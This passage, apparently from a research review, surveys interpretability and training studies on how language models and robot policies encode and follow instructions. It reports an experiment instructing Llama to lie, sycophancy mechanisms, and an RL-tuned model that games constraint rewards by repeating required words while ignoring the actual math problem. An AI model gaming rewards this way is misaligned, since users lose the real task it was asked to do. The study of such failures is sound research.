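*Weight Patching* (2026) comes closer to the question because it intervenes on components and tests the effect across six IFEval constraints: avoiding commas, adding a title, dividing the response into sections, wrapping it in quotation marks, highlighting a number of passages and writing in capitals. It uses pairs of base and tuned models, mainly Llama 3.2 3B, with some results for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. The method copies the weights of one component, either an attention head or a single MLP neuron, from the tuned model into the base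 model, then measures how far this restores the activation that a constraint's steering vector represents. This tests whether the component's own weights can help create a signal, whereas activation patching shows where a signal matters once it exists.

The same three-stage pattern appeared for all six constraints. Neurons in early layers seemed to supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed it, and later neurons turned it into output. The study examined these roles most closely for writing in capitals. Removing a few important heads sharply reduced performance on that constraint, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The important heads also attended more to the instruction than the corresponding heads in the base model did.

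The components that filled these roles had only limited overlap between constraints. To test whether they were interchangeable, the study restored the 2,000 most important early neurons for one constraint and measured the effect on all six. Recovery was usually strongest on the constraint the neurons came from, with partial recovery on others. The study describes this as a common template with partly task-specific components.

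This is evidence against the strong form of the single-mechanism hypothesis, which predicts that the neurons for one constraint should help about equally with the others. It fits the weak form better. But the weak form also predicts that the components that identify a task are shared, and the limited overlap among heads only partly supports this. A model can use the same kinds of component in the same order for different constraints without using the same components.

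The study may exaggerate the differences between constraints because it targets steering vectors built with the procedure of Stolfo and colleagues, which mostly carry the content of a request. Neurons that restore a vector for capital letters are likely to concern capital letters, even if the model also has a general mechanism for obeying. The choice of constraints could also matter, because the study used only the six whose vectors were strong enough for reliable analysis. A constraint without a strong vector, such as ending with a phrase that changes from prompt to prompt, might depend more on shared components.

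## Instructions that are encoded but not followed

*Weight Patching* distinguishes the neurons that supply the signal for a constraint from those that turn it into output. If these are separate steps, a model should sometimes encode the task correctly in its activations but give an answer that doesn't follow it. Researchers have found signs of this in chat models and, more clearly, in models that control robots. Something that favours a different response, such as a conflicting instruction or a tendency learned in training, often seems to override the instruction.

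### An instruction to lie that fails

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct either to be honest or to lie, then asked it whether statements such as "A group of lions is called a pride" were true. Sometimes the model answered truthfully when told to lie. These failures are useful because the task is clear and the model only has to reverse its answer.

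At every layer, the researchers measured activations along three directions, each the difference between two averages:

- true–false: true statements against false ones
- honest–lie: trials in which the model was honest as instructed against trials in which it lied as instructed
- success–failure: trials in which the model lied as instructed against trials in which it failed to

Failed lies looked like successful lies along the honest–lie direction but like honest answers along the success–failure direction. The activations therefore identified the task whether or not the lie succeeded, while a different direction tracked the outcome. A classifier using all three directions distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was 77% on system prompt wordings left out of training.

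The success–failure direction may reflect the model's answer rather than its compliance. A failed lie and an honest answer to the same statement end in the same word, and activations in late layers reflect the word the model is about to write. If the model fails more often on true statements, the direction will partly encode the answer "True". Making all four combinations of truth and answer equally common would remove this problem. Rocchetti and Ferrara balanced requests and responses for the same reason.

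The study also indicates roughly when an instruction takes effect. In early layers, the true–false direction was about the same whether the model was told to lie or be honest. From around layer 9 of 32, the two directions diverged, and by the later layers they were almost opposite. Yang, Chan and colleagues infer that the model first represents the truth and then transforms that representation to suit the instruction. They found the same pattern when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to lying.

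The reversal in the last layers is unsurprising, since a model told to lie should answer "False" to a true statement. The gradual change in the middle layers is more informative, but this analysis excluded failed trials. If the direction also rotates when the model fails to lie, the rotation reflects the task the model was given, not whether the model carried it out.

To find the components responsible, the researchers replaced attention heads' outputs on honest prompts with the same heads' average outputs on lying prompts. Replacing the outputs of a few middle-layer heads produced most of the change in the answer, and the rotation increased as the answer changed. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the rotation and the behaviour probably share a cause. The heads may only carry the task "lie", much as function-vector heads carry "antonym".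 Patching their outputs from successful lies into failed ones would show whether the heads also determine if a lie succeeds.

Refusal may be a comparable case, since a model could encode what a request asks for separately from whether it will decline.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

*Who is In Charge?* tests the same model on conflicting instructions. In one version, the developer's rules in the system prompt require at least ten sentences, but the user asks for fewer than five. The system prompt should take priority. In the other versions, both instructions are in the user's message, but one is attributed to a source with more social weight: a CEO rather than an intern, the journal *Nature* rather than a personal blog, or a majority rather than a minority. The dataset has 120,000 prompts covering language, length and keywords.

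Linear probes on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the response would follow the higher-priority instruction, the lower-priority one, or neither. The probes' scores rose steeply until about layer 10, and the AUROC exceeded 0.89 for all four kinds of conflict. The study concludes that the model encodes its decision early, and more strongly for system–user conflicts than for social ones.

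This AUROC is less impressive than it looks because it is a micro-average, which pools all three outcomes into one ranking. Suppose the model obeys the user in 80% of conflicts, the system prompt in 10% and neither in 10%. A probe that ignored the activations and always gave these three probabilities would have a micro-averaged AUROC of 0.85, although its AUROC for each outcome would be 0.5. The outcomes in the dataset are more unbalanced for some kinds of conflict than for others, which may also explain some of the difference between system and social conflicts.

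The rise over the first ten layers needs another explanation, since a probe can learn the base rates at any layer. By layer 10, the last token's representation may contain enough information about both instructions to predict the outcome, even if the model has made no decision about roles. Earlier work that the study cites found that models sometimes fall back on their own preferences, such as writing longer answers. A probe could then predict the outcome by detecting which role's instruction called for the longer answer.

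The probe directions for the three social conflicts were similar to one another, but the direction for system–user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to them. This is evidence against a single direction that determines which instruction the model follows. But the system–user prompts also have a different format, and Noël showed that wording alone can change a probe direction considerably.

To study how the instructions compete, *Who is In Charge?* measures how much each contributes, through the attention heads, to the score of the first token in the response. If the instruction with priority contributes *C₁* and the other contributes *C₂*, their shares are

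*S₁ = C₁/(C₁ + C₂)*,  *S₂ = C₂/(C₁ + C₂)*.

In the study, a conflict counts as detected if the shares have opposite signs, and the instruction with the positive share wins. The study found such conflicts in 25.6% of system–user prompts and 16.4% of majority–minority prompts. The system prompt won in 10.9% and the majority in 71.7%, presumably of the detected conflicts. The table describes these two figures as percentages of all prompts, but the majority can't have won in 71.7% of prompts if only 16.4% had a detected conflict.

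The study interprets this as the model detecting conflicts with the system prompt but failing to resolve them in the system prompt's favour. However, the formula can give the larger share to the wrong instruction. Suppose the system prompt lowers the chosen token's score by 3 and the user's instruction raises it by 1. The contributions add up to −2, so the system prompt's share is 1.5 and the user's is −0.5. The system prompt gets the larger share even though it pushed against the token that the model chose. The first token also reveals little about most of these constraints, since "The" can begin an answer of any length. Because the study adds up contributions from all heads and layers, it also can't show where in the model one instruction prevails.

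The steering experiment was meant to give system prompts the influence that majorities have. The steering vector was the average activation at layer 12 for majority–minority prompts minus the average for system–user prompts. The study reports that this vector strengthened instruction following regardless of role, so it could be a shared compliance direction.

The examples don't support that description well. In one test, the system prompt asked for fewer than five words and the user asked for at least 30. At steering strength 5, the model followed the user's instruction. Its answer had 29 words at strength 7 and nine at strengths 8 and 10, so none of the three obeyed either instruction. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector also shortened the answers. In another test at strength 8, the model used the word "like" 20 times when the system prompt asked for at least ten uses,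 and 339 times when it asked for fewer than two. Strong steering seems to have damaged the text, sometimes in ways that happened to satisfy one of the instructions.

### An instruction against a demonstrated pattern

A model can also stop following an instruction because earlier assistant turns in the conversation didn't follow it. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave 13 models an instruction to follow throughout a conversation, then inserted 1 to 50 assistant turns that violated it. For example, the user asks for the answer "USA" to every question, but every earlier answer is "EU".

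The researchers used 16 instructions. Five required a fixed phrase such as "USA", and eight set a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier turns contain French translations. The rest were for follow-up tests. The table shows the share of answers that followed the instruction for six of the models, averaged over conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Task |
|---|---|---|
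| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Across all 13 models, the averages ranged from 1% to 99% for fixed phrases and from 4% to 70% for tasks. The fixed-phrase averages did not correlate significantly with scores on GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge, or IFBench, which tests instruction following. The task averages had a correlation of 0.55 with IFBench scores, which just missed significance. With only 13 models, even a fairly strong correlation could fail to reach significance, so the results do not show that capability is irrelevant.

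Camassa and Shiller did not measure activations, so these behavioural findings don't show whether a model that answers "EU" still represents the instruction to answer "USA". They suggest that induction heads copy the repeated answer and overpower the representation of the task. In follow-up tests on three models, short answers remained fragile even when the model had to read and classify the question, while varied sentences on a fixed topic were much more robust. This result fits the copying explanation, but other mechanisms could also produce it. Removing induction heads from the open-weight models would test that explanation more directly.

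The content of the instruction mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to write "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, but their opposites only 6% of the time. Writing either kind of sentence is trivial, so lack of ability can't explain the difference. The difference rules out a mechanism that treats all instructions alike. It doesn't refute the strong form of the hypothesis, because a single compliance mechanism could still produce it by weighing the instruction against everything that favours another answer.

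Written reasoning gives some indication of why a model fails to follow an instruction. With reasoning enabled, Hermes-4 70B followed fixed-phrase instructions 68% of the time, up from 2%. GPT-5.2 improved from 17% to 64%, although the main results give its starting rate as 10%. In one failure, Hermes-4's reasoning restated the instruction and concluded that the answer should be "USA", but the model then wrote "EU". In another, its reasoning included the user's request for Russian but concluded from 43 French answers that the user had probably meant French. Only the first failure clearly shows a gap between encoding an instruction and following it, because in the second the model reinterpreted the task. Both examples come from one model, and written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

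Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, compared decoded information with actions more directly, though the information was about the state of a game, not an instruction. They had gpt-oss-20b fetch a key and open a door on a small grid. After reasoning, the model's moves agreed better with the game state decoded by probes, even though the probes located the player less accurately. Reasoning may help a model use information it already has. But the comparison depends on an estimate of which states the model prefers. Before reasoning, that estimate predicted only 29% of moves, barely better than guessing among four moves, so some of the improvement may come from a better estimate.

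Models are also poor at predicting whether they will comply. When Camassa and Shiller asked them to predict their next fixed-phrase answer, they were right 83.5% of the time on average. Always predicting that the model would follow the pattern would have been right 73.2% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials but did so in 93%. Asking for a prediction also changed behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41% of the time when it wasn't asked for a prediction and 14% of the time after it was. A model's self-report therefore can't replace a probe in this setting.

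### Robots that reach for the usual object

Robot models offer a cleaner test of instruction following, because researchers can keep the scene fixed, change only the instruction and see which object the robot reaches for. Their training data often pair each scene with one task, so a model can learn to choose the task from the scene alone.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into movements, and two world action models, which also learn how scenes change over time. Each instruction asked for a different object from the one that usually goes with the scene. In simulation, the robots went for the usual object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5–13.0%. Two of the models also controlled physical robots, which went for the usual object in 81% and 94% of trials.

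The models do respond to language. When Jiang, Cao and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, the success rate of one world action model, FastWAM, fell from 97.0% to 4.8% on one set of tasks. On another set, it fell only from 100% to 87.0%, so the model must have inferred most of those tasks from the scene. They also report that linear probes accurately recovered the requested object, even though the robots rarely went for it.

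A model may represent the name of the requested object without connecting it to the right part of the image. *Beyond Linear Decodability* tests for this connection by dividing the image into small patches and training a probe to tell whether each object patch belongs to the requested object. The same image appears with instructions for different objects, so a probe that detects only the objects themselves scores exactly 50%.

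Instructions that seem to be encoded but not followed may be weakly encoded as well as unused. The original version of the world action model OpenWAM usually ignored instructions, and linear probes could recover very little information about them, scoring 51.5% on average over 270 combinations of layer and component. The probes scored 77.5% on a version trained on scenes with several possible instructions, though the probing scenes came from that version's training data, which may have raised the score. On separate scenes, they scored 65.9% on a version with less of this training and 51.4% on the original.

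The researchers then trained models to make the requested object easier to decode. They trained small linear classifiers to identify the object from activations at three layers, and updated the model along with the classifiers. The new instructions came with labels marking the object but no demonstrations of the movement. The researchers discarded the classifiers before testing. The table shows how often three models carried out new instructions in familiar scenes, and their success on the original tasks.

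| Model | New instructions, before | New instructions, after | Original tasks, before | Original tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 65.1% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 29.8% | 89.0% | 88.2% |

The improvement also appeared on a physical robot whose demonstrations showed it pressing only a red button. Before the extra training, two of the models never pressed the green or blue button when asked, and the third did so in 40% of trials. Afterwards, each model succeeded in all ten of its trials.

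Better decoding did not always lead to better execution, because a model can identify the target and still fail to carry out the action. After the extra training, LingBot-VA moved objects to the requested place more often, but its success rate on placing tasks fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.2%. The share of trials in which it grasped objects properly fell from 95.2% to 64.4%. The researchers suspect that the training disrupted components that the model also uses to control movement.

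### A weak signal against a strong habit

A signal can be easy to decode and still have little effect on behaviour. Suppose a robot takes whichever object has the most points. An instruction adds 3 points to the requested object, and habit adds 10 to the usual one. The robot will always take the usual object, but a probe can recover the instruction perfectly by subtracting the constant 10. If training raises the instruction's contribution from 3 to 12, the robot will take the requested object, even though the instruction was just as decodable before training.

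*Beyond Linear Decodability* proposes that world action models work in roughly this way. Take a scene with objects A and B, where B is the usual target. Each object's activation contains its appearance, *v*. The requested object also has an instruction signal *I*, and B always has a habit signal *P*. Subtracting B's activation from A's gives

- when the instruction asks for A: *D₁ = v_A − v_B − P + I*
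- when it asks for B: *D₂ = v_A − v_B − P − I*

Half the difference between D₁ and D₂ isolates the instruction signal, *I = (D₁ − D₂)/2*. The habit signal can't be isolated this way because it is always attached to B and mixed with the difference in appearance.

The researchers tested this on OpenWAM without retraining it. Adding 32 times the instruction signal to the patches of the requested object raised success on picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. Shifting the component associated with habit from the usual object to the requested one instead raised success to 50.8%. Later layers can therefore act on these signals. However, the researchers had to know which patches to change, so the intervention gave the model the requested object's location, and the results do not show that the original model had located the object reliably.

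The effect of retraining fits the same explanation. At layer 8, the average instruction signal grew from 3.4 to 14.1 while its direction stayed similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. The component containing habit and appearance shrank only from 26.1 to 22.9. Retraining therefore seems mainly to have strengthened an existing signal.

Greater attention to the instruction does not seem to be the reason. Across 48 combinations of model and instruction, attention from image patches to the words naming the target had almost no correlation with success (−0.01). The sample is small, and averaging over all heads could hide an effect in a few of them. But Jiang, Cao and colleagues found that instruction words contributed little to actions, so the cause of the weak signal may depend on the model.

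If chat models resolve competition in a similar way, as the work on lexical task heads also suggests, they may not need a separate mechanism to determine whether they comply. Each request would have its own signal, and the model would comply when that signal was stronger than the competing ones. The success–failure direction that Yang, Chan and colleagues found could then reflect which signal was stronger, without causing the outcome. This would also explain why Stolfo and colleagues' vectors sometimes helped even when the prompt already stated the constraint.

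The robot tasks are simpler than most chat instructions, though, because each scene has one usual object and the robot makes one main choice. A ban on the word "experience" in a resume has to override the model's usual wording at every point where the word is likely.

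## What instruction tuning changes, and whether it carries over to new instructions

Extra training made robots follow instructions they had previously ignored, and in OpenWAM it seems mainly to have strengthened a signal the model already had. Chat models also learn to follow instructions through extra training, after learning to predict text. If training on some instructions improves compliance with others, the model may use a shared mechanism to comply with both. Or it may have learned only to answer requests instead of continuing the text, and already had the separate skills it needs for the answers.

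A base model has learned only to predict text. Given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". Instruction tuning, which usually means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains it on *k* pairs of instructions and responses by minimizing

*−(1/k) Σᵢ log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)*.

Preference tuning, such as DPO, instead uses judgements of which responses are better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses, and a program rewards those that satisfy the constraints. According to *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), early studies found that tuning on a collection of language tasks improved performance on other tasks.

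### Instruction words and instruction verbs

An early comparison of models before and after tuning found changes in how they use the instruction. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA with its tuned version Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. They measured how much each prompt word *x* matters to each response word *y* by the drop in probability when *x* is missing:

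*I(x, y) = p(y | prompt, earlier response) − p(y | prompt without x, earlier response)*.

They estimated this drop from gradients, rescaled the estimates and discarded small values. For each prompt word, they then divided the sum of its scores *Sₘ* over the response by *(Σₘ Sₘ⁴)^¼*. This measure is high when a word influences the response throughout. For example, before any further normalization, a prompt word that matters equally to 16 response words gets 16/2 = 8, while one that matters to a single word gets 1.

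Instruction words scored higher when Vicuna followed the instruction than when it didn't. The averages were 1.23 when it did and 0.89 when it didn't on one set of prompts, 1.62 and 1.28 on another, and 1.46 and 0.93 on a third. The scores were also higher in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three sets. However, they can only be computed once the response exists. In one example, both models began by repeating an email they had been asked to analyse, and LLaMA never went on to analyse it. A response that copies the email will depend more on the email's words than on the instruction, whatever caused the failure.

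Wu and colleagues also examined the weights of the attention heads to see which pairs of words each head relates. For 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", they looked at the heads where the number of word pairs involving the verb changed after instruction tuning, and calculated the share where it rose. In the first eight layers, this share was 66% in the LLaMA family and 69% in the Mistral family, compared with 50% and 53% for ordinary verbs. In later layers, the differences were not statistically significant.

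Instruction tuning changed the feed-forward layers less. ChatGPT labelled the main directions in their weights by the kind of task each might help with. After tuning, the share labelled as suited to writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, and the share for translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%.

Having more attention heads that respond to "write" and "classify" would help a model recognize what the user wants. This fits the weak form of the single-mechanism hypothesis, in which shared components identify the task. But a comparison of weights can't show that these heads cause Vicuna to follow instructions, and it doesn't distinguish recognizing a request from carrying it out.

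### Training on responses alone, or on poems

Tuning can produce a model that follows instructions even when the training data omits the instructions or covers only one narrow task. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. In "response tuning", they trained on 1,030 good responses with the instructions deleted. In "single-task finetuning", they kept the prompts but used only one kind of task, such as writing a poem with a given title.

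They then compared each model's answers to general requests with answers from the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning. A language model judged the answers, with an adjustment for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
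| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write Python answered a question about the names of US states in prose. A model trained on math did too. Its answers to most requests ended with four hash marks and a number, like the solutions in its training data, but it fully adopted the style of those solutions only on requests that resembled math problems. By contrast, a model trained on chess answered almost everything with a chess game.

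To explain why response tuning works, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models already match responses to instructions. They took two instruction–response pairs at random and checked whether

*p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)*.

The inequality held 80.4% of the time in the Llama 2 base model and 77.4% after instruction tuning, so tuning did not improve the match. But this is an easy test of following instructions, because a tiramisu recipe shares its topic with a request for one, and a random response usually doesn't. A test of constraints would compare two responses to the same request. For example, if the prompt asks for a resume in lower case, the test would compare a lower-case resume with the same resume in normal capitals.

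A base model can match responses to requests and still not answer, because it prefers text that is not a response at all. Hewitt and colleagues showed how little may be needed to correct this. They left the Llama 2 base model unchanged and multiplied its probability for each next word by a factor from three handwritten rules:

*pₐ(w) = p_base(w) · p_rules(w) / Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, penalize words already used in it, and raise or lower 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.90 to an angle bracket that would open another formatting tag, 0.06 to "Tiramisu" and 0.04 to "The". If a rule makes the bracket 100 times less likely relative to the other words, its probability falls to about 0.08 and that of "Tiramisu" rises to 0.55. The rule contains nothing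 about tiramisu.

With all three rules, the win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, about the same as after training on math or poems. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The answers were coherent but often poor, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of their three published samples really good. They also tuned the rules by hand on a separate set of requests.

### A general mechanism or a change of style

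These results fit two explanations of why a model trained on poems writes recipes when asked. Training on poems may strengthen a general process that reads a request and carries it out, which then also works for recipes. Or the model may learn that a prompt in this format calls for an answer that eventually stops, and write a recipe because its original training associated the word "recipe" with the form of a recipe.

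The handwritten rules support the explanation that tuning changes the model's style, at least for basic requests. The rules do not depend on the instruction, so everything in the answer that fits the instruction must come from the base model. Chess also fits this explanation, because nearly all games begin with one of a few moves, and a model that has learned to open every answer with such a move will go on to write a game. However, the chess prompts gave only the players' ratings, so training on them may also have done little to exercise a mechanism for following instructions.

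*URIAL*, a study of untuned models that Hewitt and colleagues build on, likewise found that tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words, such as transitions. In good responses, the base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens itself. Changing only a minority of tokens can still be complex. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, a weak chess engine may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which of its other moves to change, and how, can require great skill.

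None of this shows much about how models follow constraints. A general judge of quality will reward a decent recipe, and the base model's training data contains many recipes. It contains far fewer recipes without the letter "e", and a change of style that applies to every prompt can't make the model write one only when instructed to.

### Tuned and untuned models compared

Later comparisons suggest that tuning changes some internal representations much more than others. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, reports that the direction separating true from false statements is very similar in the base and tuned models, and that interventions using it transfer from one to the other. The refusal direction differs between the two models and transfers poorly from the base model to the tuned one. If refusal helps determine whether a model complies, tuning seems to create or reshape that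 part of compliance more than it changes the representation of truth.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. On ordinary web text, their activations had a similar structure at every depth. On prompts that test instruction following, the later layers were much less similar. The study suggests that later layers may perform the functions that tuning targets. But late activations also reflect the word the model is about to produce. After an instruction, the base model may be about to write another instruction, while the tuned model is about to answer. The later layers would then differ even if tuning had changed only the style of the output.

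Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, is the clearest case of tuning strengthening something that already existed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found the same mechanism in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Heads that retrieve the right answer had almost the same effect in both. Across all the early heads that carry the stated opinion, the effect was about 1.33 times as strong after tuning. For the ten strongest in the tuned model, it more than doubled, from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116, but choosing heads for their strength after tuning exaggerates the increase.

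Opinions differ from instructions, but in both cases words from the prompt compete with what the model would otherwise say. A similar amplification could explain why Stolfo and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues found that vectors from tuned models often work in base models. Amplifying the signals for many instructions could also improve compliance with all of them without giving them a common compliance direction.

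### Constraints that the model has not practised

If tuning builds a general ability to comply, a model that follows IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint should also follow others. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested this with IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts with 58 new kinds of constraint, such as using at least a given number of pronouns, writing every *n*th word in French or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In 2025, many models, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, but leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B scored below 50% on IFBench.

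Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the IFEval constraints. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores could also come from difficulty, because they chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model trained on neither. Researchers would have to train one model on the IFBench constraints and compare it with one that was not trained on them to separate the effects of novelty and difficulty.

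The researchers wrote 29 more kinds of constraint, combined them with those from IFEval, and used reinforcement learning to train models on about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. None of the training constraints appear in IFBench.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO version), before | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO version), after | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, after | 87.8% | 53.7% |

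Tülu gained more percentage points on the new constraints (IFBench) than on the familiar ones (IFEval), but it also started with a lower score on the new ones. Training removed 26% of its errors on IFBench and 59% on IFEval. The improvement therefore carried over to new constraints, but less completely than the raw gains suggest.

Training may have improved performance on new instructions by teaching skills. The researchers designed the new training constraints to teach basic operations that models lacked, such as counting and copying from the prompt, and many IFBench constraints require the same operations. Tülu's score on IFBench constraints about individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, while its score on those about counting rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. A general willingness to obey would not by itself explain such uneven gains, although the constraints also differ in difficulty.

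Pyatkin and colleagues also found that models generalized better when trained on more kinds of constraint and on several constraints per prompt. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt helped even though prompts in IFEval contain at most three and those in IFBench at most two. The numbers in the constraints also mattered, since a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on that lower range. If models had learned only to obey the stated limit, the training range should not have mattered, so part of what they learned seems tied to particular lengths.

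When the researchers left out one category of constraints at a time from training, performance on IFEval fell most without the length or keyword constraints, and hardly at all without those on letter case or format. The small drops for case and format are weak evidence of transfer, because Tülu had less to learn in those categories. Before any of this training, it already scored 82.9% on case and 94.2% on format, compared with 68.6% on length. A better test of transfer is each category's own score when the model trains only on the others.

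When reinforcement learning and DPO started from the same Tülu model and used the same prompts, almost all of reinforcement learning's advantage was on constraints like those in training. It scored 89.7% on IFEval, which tests such constraints, and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, which tests new constraints, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%.

*VerIF* (2025) reports a similar pattern after reinforcement learning on five broad types of constraint: length, keyword, format, content and style. Performance improved on most constraint types in IFEval, including some that the training data did not cover, but it improved more on the covered types. It did not clearly improve on constraints about how a response starts or ends.

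### Obeying the constraint and ignoring the request

Some of the improvement on new constraints may come from models putting the constraints ahead of the task itself. After reinforcement learning, one model received a math problem about a flower shop, with instructions to include words such as "call" and "shoulder", use "interview" at least five times and write at least 972 words. It repeated the required words and never attempted the problem. When GPT-4.1 graded responses on the task alone, ignoring the constraints, it scored the trained model lower than the original. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

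A tendency to put any constraint ahead of the base request would be a general change that raises scores on every kind of constraint. It is closer to a general compliance mechanism than a shared counting skill is. But a model could acquire this tendency by giving less weight to the request, much as Hewitt's rules work by making other text less likely.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance. When a response satisfied a constraint, they added 1 to its reward if a separate model of human preferences rated it above a threshold, and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. The resulting model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to the original, and 86.1% on IFEval, but only 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for the model trained without this correction. Much of the gain on new constraints may have depended on neglecting the base request. Training also stopped after 1,100 steps, so the corrected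 model's lower score may just reflect less training.

### Uneven compliance within one prompt

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models follow several instructions at once. Its 4,000 prompts were for marketing emails, reviews and similar texts, and each included 1 to 20 constraints from a list of 21. The table shows how often five of the models followed five of the constraints.

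| Constraint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organize the body into lists with dashes | 96.9% | 33.6% | 7.0% | 42.2% | 66.3% |
| Keep the body to 2–3 paragraphs | 76.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% | 99.2% | 84.8% |
| Keep paragraphs to 2–4 sentences | 87.2% | 62.1% | 87.4% | 64.0% | 81.6% |
| Avoid given keywords | 82.2% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
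| Reach a set level of readability | 77.4% | 68.0% | 41.7% | 54.0% | 60.2% |

Suppose each model had a single level of compliance *a*, each constraint had a difficulty *d*, and the chance of following it were

*P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))*.

Llama is far ahead of Qwen on lists but far behind it on the number of paragraphs, which contradicts the prediction that the model with the highest *a* would do best on every constraint. Purpura and colleagues conclude that compliance is not a "monolithic capability".

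That conclusion is about behaviour, and conflicts between constraints may explain part of the variation in behaviour. A text organized into lists may not count as two or three paragraphs, and in the table the models that write lists most reliably are the worst at keeping to the paragraph limit. The models may differ in which constraint they favour when both apply, and even a model with a single compliance mechanism would have to choose between them.

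A more direct test of a shared mechanism is whether responses that comply with one constraint also tend to comply with others. If a general internal state made the model more compliant in some responses than in others, compliance with most pairs of constraints should be positively correlated. Purpura and colleagues found correlations stronger than 0.2 for only certain pairs, and some of those were negative. For example, responses that used the required keywords tended to miss the readability target.

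The strongest positive correlation discussed, 0.87 in DeepSeek-R1, is between the constraints requiring a clear purpose and unambiguous language. But the model failed each one in only about 0.1% of responses. Each constraint appears in about 2,000 prompts (4,000 × 10.5 / 21), so the correlation depends on two or three failures. Compliance with many other constraints is also close to 100%, so a shared state would be hard to detect among them.

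Compliance fell in nearly all models when a prompt had more than 15 constraints. This could mean that constraints compete for a common resource, but *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports that compliance falls twice as fast for structural constraints as for lexical ones as the number of constraints grows.

Position seems to matter too. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. The advantage of early constraints is hard to interpret because only prompts with at least 19 constraints have a 19th. Results for first place come from prompts with an average of 10.5 constraints, and results for 19th place come from prompts with an average of 19.5. Early constraints would therefore look easier even if position had no effect. The advantage of late constraints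 is better evidence that position matters, because this bias would reduce it.

### From behaviour to mechanism

Improvement on new constraints does not show that a model has a shared compliance mechanism. Hewitt's handwritten rules are the clearest evidence that broad improvement can occur without any internal change. With the rules, the model answers a much wider range of requests. But the rules change only the output probabilities, so the base model's activations for any given text are the same with or without them, and a probe would give the same scores. Broad improvement can also come from a shared skill such as counting, or from a lower priority for the base request.

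The reverse inference fails as well. Heo and colleagues found that compliance probes hardly transfer to new constraint types, but training can still improve compliance with constraints that the model has not practised. Suppose a model represents a ban on a word along one direction, *u₁*, and a request for JSON along a perpendicular one, *u₂*. It obeys when the signal is stronger than its habit of writing something else:

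| | Signal before training | Signal after training | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ban | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| JSON | 5 | 10 | 7 |

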